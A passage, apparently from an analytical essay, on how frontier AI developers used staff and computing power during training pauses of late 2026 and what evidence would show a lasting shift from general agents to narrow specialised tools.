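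The frontier developers say that the staff who changed jobs during the pauses of late 2026 went mainly to security and monitoring. The companies' leaders did not propose building narrow tools instead of general agents. Outsiders can't tell how the companies used the computing power freed by the pauses. A company that postpones a training run can use the chips for safety experiments, for its customers or for research on the next model.

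This is roughly what one would expect from people who think that control is not ready yet. A company that hopes to resume training in January has no reason to retrain its staff in biology or look for customers among drug companies. Narrow tools would become the main business only for a developer that had given up on general agents for many years or for good, and no leading developer has said it has done so. We therefore can't tell from their conduct so far whether they would turn to narrow tools if they lost faith in controlling general agents.

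Sales figures would be limited evidence of whether effort had moved to narrow tools. A laboratory that uses a general agent only for chemistry adds to the revenue from agents, although a narrow tool might have worked as well. A product that looks specialised may run on a general model, so its sales would help pay for the next general model. Better evidence of a lasting move would be multi-year budgets for training specialised models, or researchers leaving frontier teams for such work and staying after the pauses ended.
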